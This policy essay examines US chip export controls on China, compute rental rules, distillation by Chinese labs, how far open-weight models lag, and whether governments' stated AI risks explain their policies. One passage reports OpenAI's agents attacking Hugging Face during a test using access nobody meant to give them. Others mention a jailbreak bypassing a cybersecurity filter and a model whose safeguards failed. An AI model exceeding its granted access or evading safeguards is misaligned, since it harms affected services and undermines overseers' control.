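In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is a generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which officials would judge each licence application individually instead of presuming they would refuse it.

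Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) lists the conditions for selling the chip to China. The sales must not reduce the supply for American customers, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*, China could import no more than half as many chips as American buyers bought, and the US government would take up to 25% of the revenue.

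Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the department approved 879,868, made by Nvidia and its American rival AMD. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) summarises these figures, which come from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July the department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few" (Shepardson and Freifeld). Nvidia says it has since stopped them.

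Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that the US approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, the largest approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military firms. At roughly the training speed of the older H100, Alibaba's 75,000 chips could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in China's own export proposal, in about 39 days.

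Most of these chips stayed out of China even though Washington had licensed them, so the episode is weak evidence of how well chip controls work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* credits export controls with "extraordinary benefits" and recommends tightening them. A former congressman argues the opposite in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening with chips, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

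Huawei's growth matters, but chip counts leave out how fast each chip is. The satellite comparison is also mainly about lost sales, and a control can reduce sales and still delay an adversary. A more serious problem for the controls is that Chinese developers have responded to the chip shortage by learning to manage with fewer. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* says many Chinese models run efficiently partly for this reason, for example by activating only the parts of the model needed to answer a question.

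### Rented computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced AI chips could still rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as the United States tightened its rules on sales to China. Smugglers may have taken some of the chips to China, but a Chinese developer did not need smuggled chips if a data centre in Malaysia would rent it time on the same kind.

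The Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to advanced chips abroad on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give companies from China, or from a group of countries that includes Russia and Iran, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates the limit to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. With that many chips, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than ten years.

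The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones. A Chinese company could presumably still rent smaller amounts of computing in unconnected places, which might be enough to run finished models but would be awkward for a single large training run. The limit's effect also depends heavily on what suppliers find out. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the centre cannot or will not explain this, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

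The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so a Malaysian firm may need American permission to equip a data centre in Malaysia when an American competitor there does not. This considerably restricts middle powers trying to build their own computing capacity.

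Lawyers doubt that the Commerce Department has the power to control remote use, as with the June order on Anthropic's models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites the department's earlier advice that it lacked this power. Commerce now maintains that its rules have covered such rentals since 2023. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. That deadline falls in mid-February 2027, so it is too early to tell how well the rule works.

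### Megaspeed and the Entity List

A rule on customers works only if it is enforced, and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is discouraging. American investigators had been examining since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, Nvidia put the company on its own no-sell list in June 2025. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing rejects the allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

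Companies on the US trade blacklist need a licence for anything subject to US export regulations, and The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that officials will generally refuse to grant one. The latest additions were the first since October 2025, according to Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*, a reposted Reuters story. Reuters also found that the administration had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Some chips still get past the controls. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* says that Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, was recently found in a data centre that China Telecom uses.

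### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration by attaching chip controls to the annual defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got one of these measures removed, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority access to AI chips. This year three measures remained in the bill after negotiations between the House and the Senate, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, published on 4 December. The bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

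The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. If it passes, the November rule on rentals should have a stronger legal basis. Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. An American security measure would then override an ally's decision about its own exports.

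The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or monitor inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia called this untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia told specialised cloud companies outside the United States to adopt tracking software. Tracking would make smuggling harder and could help inspectors under a future treaty. Foreign governments may dislike having computers on their soil send data to American auditors. The administration had commented on the three measures without endorsing them when The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) appeared in November.

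### Copied answers and stolen weights

Distillation needs fewer chips than training a comparable model from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fake accounts and about 16 million exchanges to copy abilities of its Claude models. iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says* reports that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, a company that distills can stay close behind the frontier as long as it can keep opening accounts.

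In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the charge as an attack on China's progress. According to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the government had used neither as of mid-October. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its products to make copying harder.

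Nobody knows how much time distillation saves. Anthropic told reporters it could not precisely quantify the gains but considered them "substantial" (Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). The commentator Zvi thinks copying from Claude explains part of the ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but nowhere near all of it (*On Kimi K3*).

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is indirectly linked to weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against helping with bioweapons. But the campaigns it describes concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use, which could make a model more useful for biology without teaching it much biology. Anthropic also argues that chip controls limit distillation, since a company needs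 chips to train on the copied answers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing these competitors, although that doesn't make its evidence wrong.

Theft of model weights would remove the delay. CNN reports that Google's threat researchers now count weights among the high-value targets for espionage and extortion. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. Export law does little to prevent theft because it relies on exporters applying for licences. Protection depends on the developer's security, so a government that relies on a model staying closed has good reason to set minimum security standards.

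### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

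Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the lag at about four months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

In tests of cyberattack capability by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), two open models from 2026 were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI warns that defenders now have less time to prepare, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. A newer estimate from Epoch, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap at six to seven months. When AISI and its American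 counterpart tested Kimi K3 together, it was still well behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

New tests are needed before these figures can be applied to biological weapons. Cyber tasks are easy to score and developers train heavily on code, whereas practical biology depends on different data and on the user's laboratory skills and resources. The lag in biology could be longer or shorter, and there seems to be no public measurement of it.

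The usual figures may also overstate how quickly a lone criminal catches up. Mozilla's suggested setup for running Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below it. A state or a well-funded group could afford the larger machines. An individual could pay a hosting company to run the model, but would leave a customer record.

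### The time gained for biology

A closed model may become able to give someone with basic training serious help with a known pathogen, but its developer can keep strong filters on it. The danger grows when an open model reaches the same level, because users can remove its guardrails (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026).

Two defences might be ready by then. The American rules on DNA orders take full effect in October 2027. A vaccine might take 11 months, as the first Covid-19 vaccines did between the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020 and authorisation that December. The table uses lags for general and cyber capabilities because no biological lag is available.

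| Assumed lag | Open model arrives | Wait until the DNA rules apply fully | Wait until a vaccine begun today is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (best open model, December 2026) | March 2027 | 7 months | 8 months |
| 4 months (Epoch's estimate) | April 2027 | 6 months | 7 months |
| 7 months (top of AISI's cyber range) | July 2027 | 3 months | 4 months |

The open model arrives first in every row. A country that began writing its rules only when the model crossed the threshold would do worse. The American DNA policy, which President Trump ordered in May 2025, will take full effect 29 months after the order. Vaccine developers can start early only if they know which pathogen to prepare for. But vaccine funders have set a goal of 100 days, and a vaccine that met it would be ready in mid-March, just before an open model four months behind.

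The developer could give the government more warning by reporting any danger it finds before launch. If it finds the danger in testing two months before the model goes on sale and tells the government at once, a four-month lag becomes six months of warning. Keeping the model off the market would probably add more time, since outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use.

Export controls do not account for the whole lag. Open models would presumably trail even without them, because building a leading model is hard and many of the best developers keep their weights closed. If the lag is four months with the controls and would have been three without them, the controls have added one month. Nobody has measured this difference well, so supporters and critics of the controls can both cite the same four-month lag as evidence.

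### Computing limits and small biological tools

Limits on chips affect large general-purpose models much more than biological design tools. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, reflected this difference. It required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

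One hundred H100 chips could perform 10<sup>23</sup> operations in about a month but would need about 79 years for 10<sup>26</sup>. The smaller run would use far fewer chips than the November rule's limit of roughly 750. It would also be hard to detect from outside, whereas the largest AI data centres can draw a gigawatt or more of electricity, according to R&D World.

Chip limits still offer some protection against biological misuse, because a beginner may need a large general-purpose model to operate a biological design tool. But a trained group could use the tool without that help, so tighter chip controls would barely slow it. To reduce the risk from trained groups, governments would do better to control access to hazardous biological data and screen DNA orders.

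### Using the delay

Smuggled chips, fake accounts and a lag of only a few months show the limits of controls, but even a short delay is useful if someone uses the time. In the example, if a matching open model were available immediately, it would be in circulation for ten months before the DNA rules applied fully. A four-month lag cuts that period by 40%, to six months, though the defences are still late. In cybersecurity, Mozilla and other companies with early access to Mythos have already used a head start well.

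The value of a delay depends on what governments and companies do with the time. In biology, funding for screening, disease monitoring and vaccine research has to come before a model crosses the threshold, because four months is too short to build a laboratory. An unused delay postpones the danger but leaves people no safer when the open model arrives. Meanwhile, allied hospitals and researchers lose access to the model if the controls also apply to them.

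A lead this short also limits how long developers can slow down to test for loss of control. By Raschka's measure, closed models are 93 days ahead of the best open one, or about two releases at the current pace. OpenAI's two-week pause in August equaled about 15% of that lead. A three-month halt would use up nearly all of it, unless competitors stopped too.

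## Whether the stated risks explain what governments do

Officials have cited the dangers of AI to justify very different policies, including an export order that affected allies, subsidies for national developers and licences for exporting models. Some of these policies fit the stated danger poorly. Sceptics conclude that the danger is overstated, or that it gives governments and large companies a respectable reason for things they already wanted.

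### The sceptics' case

The best-known version is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that terrorists will find some use for chatbots, as people in most fields do. But they argue that this does not make bioterrorism an AI risk, just as terrorists' use of the internet does not make it an internet risk, because limits on dangerous materials and equipment work whether or not the attacker has a chatbot.

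They also doubt that developers can build a model nobody can misuse, because the purpose of a request is often unclear. A persuasive email might be for marketing or fraud. A strict model refuses honest users, and a criminal can still split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent.

The essay calls catastrophic loss of control "speculative", meaning that the risk may turn out to be zero. Astronomers faced similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible", its makers would shut it down and redesign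 it.

The incidents of 2026 weaken that argument. During a test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face using access nobody had meant to give them, before anyone had trusted them with important work. But the attack also supports the essay's preference for defences outside the model, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.

Many defenders of open-weight models share the essay's objections to limiting who can have powerful AI. The essay argues that if thousands of services depend on a few closed models, a flaw in one model affects every service that uses it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only employees of a few companies would have the access needed for the deepest safety research, and the limits would have to become harsher as training got cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open models could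 make a superintelligent system harder to control, if such a system is possible, and advise governments to be cautious in promoting open models. Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which campaigns for open models.

Other critics take the dangers seriously but distrust how politicians use them. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accuses governments of citing national security to remove safeguards. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. One of his examples is OpenAI's March 2025 advice to the White House, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

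Narayanan and Kapoor worry that fear of AI will give the state too much control over developers. Abiri has the opposite concern, that the state will have too little control because of fear of China. American policy provides evidence for both concerns, since the administration promised to leave companies alone but also switched off two of their models.

### Governments that put development first

Many governments have publicly endorsed the sceptics' priorities. Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the Delhi declaration of February 2026, which begins with access to AI and economic growth (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Security is one of its seven themes, and there the declaration recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". It doesn't mention weapons or human control of AI. The declaration is weak evidence of what the 90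 governments believe, because a text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran could all endorse had to avoid most disputes.

The American delegation was more direct. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, complained of an atmosphere of fear in international forums and said, "We must replace that fear with hope." He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks the world left unused for decades. He was also promoting American exports. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he urged other countries to build "sovereign" AI on American technology. Less than four months later, his government cut off foreign users' access to two American models.

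Comparisons of national strategies find a similar emphasis on growth. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found national security among the objectives of 45% of the strategies it examined, and international collaboration in 65%. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African strategies, found that every country it covered presented AI as a route to development. Nigeria linked it to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy. The strategies covered safety unevenly and focused mostly on near-term harms. A government with no frontier developer can do little about a training run in California, which may explain its silence on loss of control better than a lack of concern does.

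### Securitisation

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) defines securitisation, a term used by scholars of international relations, as the process by which powerful actors such as governments identify something as an existential threat and so legitimise extraordinary measures against it. The term describes how people argue for a policy, and it applies whether the danger is real or imaginary.

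*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that the public, the legislature or other important groups also have to accept the claim that AI threatens the nation, and that they resist it more when they know the technology from experience. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may struggle to see it as a threat, while a pathogen or a hostile state is easier to fear because people have less direct experience of it.

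*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists three features that make a measure extraordinary: acting on expected harm, restricting people other than those who would cause the harm, and bypassing normal lawmaking. The paper predates the order of 12 June, which had all three. Officials acted on what users might do with Fable 5, placed the burden on Anthropic and its customers, and imposed the order by letter without public consultation.

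The essay describes how the United States once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This episode is a good precedent for the dispute over cyber tools, which defenders need as much as attackers do. It is less helpful for biology, because few ordinary users need detailed advice on growing a dangerous virus.

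How officials describe a danger also affects the remedy they choose. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) compares 25 American texts and distinguishes the language of threat, which names an adversary and calls for urgent action, from the language of risk, which looks for causes and calls for monitoring and regulation. The paper labels passages by theme. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI refers to China 696 times, and 10.67% of its labels were for militarisation and 3.34% for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, 1.60% were for militarisation and 20.32% for regulation. The two texts come from different kinds of institution and different presidencies, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

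Loss of control is hard to describe as a threat because there may be no adversary. This could help explain why governments that think mainly about adversaries have done more to restrict access to models than to supervise how developers train them.

Governments associate the word "safety" with different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words appeared close together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. Safety was most closely associated with "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that the three governments are regulating fundamentally different objects. Word patterns alone can't establish that, and the American texts included Biden's order, which Trump has revoked. But the finding is a useful warning that two governments can both promise safe AI when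 one means a product certificate and the other means a check on political content.

### Three tests

Studies of language show how officials argue, but their actions are better evidence of their motives. If a risk is the reason for a policy, the policy should target that risk, and the government should be willing to give something up for it and keep it in place when companies object.

The first test should be fairly strict, because officials can mention a danger in the preamble to almost anything. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts only provisions that act on a risk specific to general-purpose AI, and excludes those that developments in AI merely prompted. It treats loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as the two clearest such risks.

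A measure that requires a government to give something up is better evidence that it fears a risk than a promise, which is easy to make. In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February both governments had declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit accepted. A measure that brings in revenue is also poor evidence of fear, since the government might have wanted it anyway. So is a measure that mainly burdens foreigners.

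The American rules on synthetic DNA, for example, pass the first two tests, because they directly target biological misuse and federally funded scientists must spend time and money complying with them. It is unclear whether they pass the third. Private buyers are exempt, but that may be due less to lobbying than to the limits of presidential power, since a president can attach conditions to federal grants without a new law.

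A government that fails a test is not necessarily insincere. It may be slow, short of money or acting in secret. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares seven countries and the European Union, also warns that a commitment on paper does not show that anyone complies with it. The table's ratings of each government's main instruments are therefore based on what that government had publicly done by early December 2026. "Untested" means that the government had not yet asked companies for much they would resist.

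| Government | Risks named | Danger blamed on | Main instruments | Aimed at the two dangers? | Accepts a cost? | Survives commercial pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control mostly as a research problem | Terrorists, rival states, unreliable suppliers | Export controls, voluntary testing, DNA screening | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Britain | Both dangers, cyberattacks | Criminals and terrorists, but also the models | Testing institute, biosecurity spending | Yes | Yes | Untested |
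| European Union | Both dangers, cyberattacks, manipulation | Companies that provide the models | Legal duties backed by fines | Yes | Yes | So far |
| China | Both dangers, cyberattacks, harmful content | Terrorists and other non-state actors | Content rules, proposed export licences | Partly | Little | Not for open weights |
| Canada | Cyber and national security threats in general | Foreign governments that could withdraw access | Domestic computing power | No | Little | Untested |
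| India | Loss of control, deepfakes, attacks on infrastructure | Malicious users, faulty systems | Subsidised computing power, voluntary guidelines | No | Little | Untested |

The US government has the most uneven record. Its June order reduced sales at Anthropic, an American company, and damaged some goodwill among allies. But officials were already in a dispute with Anthropic, so the order was less of a sacrifice than it would have been against a company they favoured. No binding federal policy yet addresses loss of control inside private laboratories.

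Britain has funded work on both dangers through its biosecurity programme and its unit for rogue AI agents. Ministers have not yet required developers to do anything they would refuse to do voluntarily, so it is hard to say how the policy would fare if developers opposed it.

The EU's duties apply to Mistral as well as to American companies, so they burden a developer the EU wants to succeed. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the EU has revised the timetable for several of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. It kept the dates for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers over those models began in August as planned. The EU's commitment to these duties will face a harder test when a fine or a recall would hurt European customers.

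China's proposed export ban targets malicious code, while its advice on weapons knowledge remains non-binding. Automatic licences would let Chinese companies continue the open releases that win them users abroad. By contrast, since 2023 Beijing has made companies pay to keep chatbots politically acceptable. It can clearly impose costs on its industry when it cares enough about a danger, but it has not yet done so for biological weapons.

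Canada is giving its safety institute less than a fortieth of what it has committed to computing power. This spending matches its strategy, which focuses mainly on the risk of losing access to foreign technology. India's policy also fits its stated priorities, which are access and growth. In both countries the official reasons explain the policy fairly well, but they have little to do with weapons or loss of control over AI.

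### Chips for a rival

American officials spent much of 2026 warning about Chinese AI. Yet by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, with the US government taking a share of the revenue.

The chip sales strongly support the sceptical view, because the US government stood to profit from weakening its own export control. Supporters of the sales can answer that the chips were a generation old and that Chinese developers who rely on American chips remain open to American pressure. But officials who thought the danger urgent would have had little reason to make a share of the revenue part of the deal. The administration also kept DeepSeek off its trade blacklist to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

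In November the same department changed direction and restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which will presumably lose Nvidia some business. Commercial and diplomatic aims seem to have outweighed the security concern for part of the year and then carried less weight against it.

The chip approvals are weak evidence of how seriously Washington takes biological weapons, since a terrorist does not need a data centre full of chips. They are harder to reconcile with officials' stated concern about loss of control, because they would help more developers reach the frontier, and a race leaves less time for testing. They are hardest to reconcile with the argument that the United States has to stay ahead of China to be safe.

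### Cyber controls before biological ones

Anthropic's warning on 9 June about Mythos 5 and chemical or biological weapons led to no public government action. Three days later, the Commerce Department restricted the same model and its public version because of a way to bypass a cybersecurity filter. The new DNA screening policy, the main American measure against biological misuse, arrived 15 months late.

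The sceptical explanation is that officials mention pandemics in speeches but act when software companies and banks feel threatened. This has some merit, since Amazon and other companies could call the administration in June, while future pandemic victims have nobody to call for them.

Other explanations are less cynical. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners, whereas the reported jailbreak affected a model that anyone could use. A tester can demonstrate a software flaw within an afternoon, while the best biological trial took more than a year. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that defences against biological weapons should be applied when people buy materials, DNA screening is a more suitable control than an order against a chatbot.

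Kapoor and Narayanan also offer a reason for the difference in speed. Strengthening society's defences takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, all of which the federal government handles badly, while an order against one company takes a single executive decision. A government could therefore be sincerely worried about both dangers and still act much faster on the one it can address with such an order.

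That explains some of the delay, but 15 months is a long time for a measure the president had ordered. The record suggests that biological risk influences American policy without being a high priority. A better comparison would be the government's response to an equally concrete biological demonstration, such as proof that a publicly sold model had given a beginner working help with a dangerous virus, but no such case is public.

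### Why mixed motives do not settle the question

The danger could be real even if every government in the table had a selfish reason for its policy. Motives help explain why officials cite a laboratory trial, but don't change what it found. A government's failure to act doesn't show that the risk is absent either, since governments neglected to prepare for pandemics, a known danger, long before AI chatbots existed.

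The sceptics' claim about companies has a similar weakness. Some say that talk of catastrophe lets technology executives dominate the debate and promote self-regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that executives are probably prominent because they already have power and money, and that such talk strengthens the case for regulating their companies now. Companies do try to shape rules in their favour, as Anthropic's draft bill showed, but they would try that with any rules.

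Self-interested measures can also protect other people. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons programme to make its adversaries less likely to acquire such weapons, and that this made the whole world safer. A rule requiring developers to guard their model weights against Chinese spies would also keep those weights from terrorists. They accept that rivalry between states can make governments less cautious and agreements harder to reach. They also repeat a warning from Ole Wæver, one of the scholars who developed the theory of securitisation, that states may use securitisation to expand their own power.

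Motives are more useful for predicting which measures will last. The American government has its own reasons to keep model weights secure, so an ally can expect it to continue. It has fewer reasons to keep an ally's hospital connected during a crisis, or to slow a developer whose success it is counting on. In those cases, a foreign government would be unwise to rely on Washington's stated concern for safety without a binding commitment or a fallback of its own.
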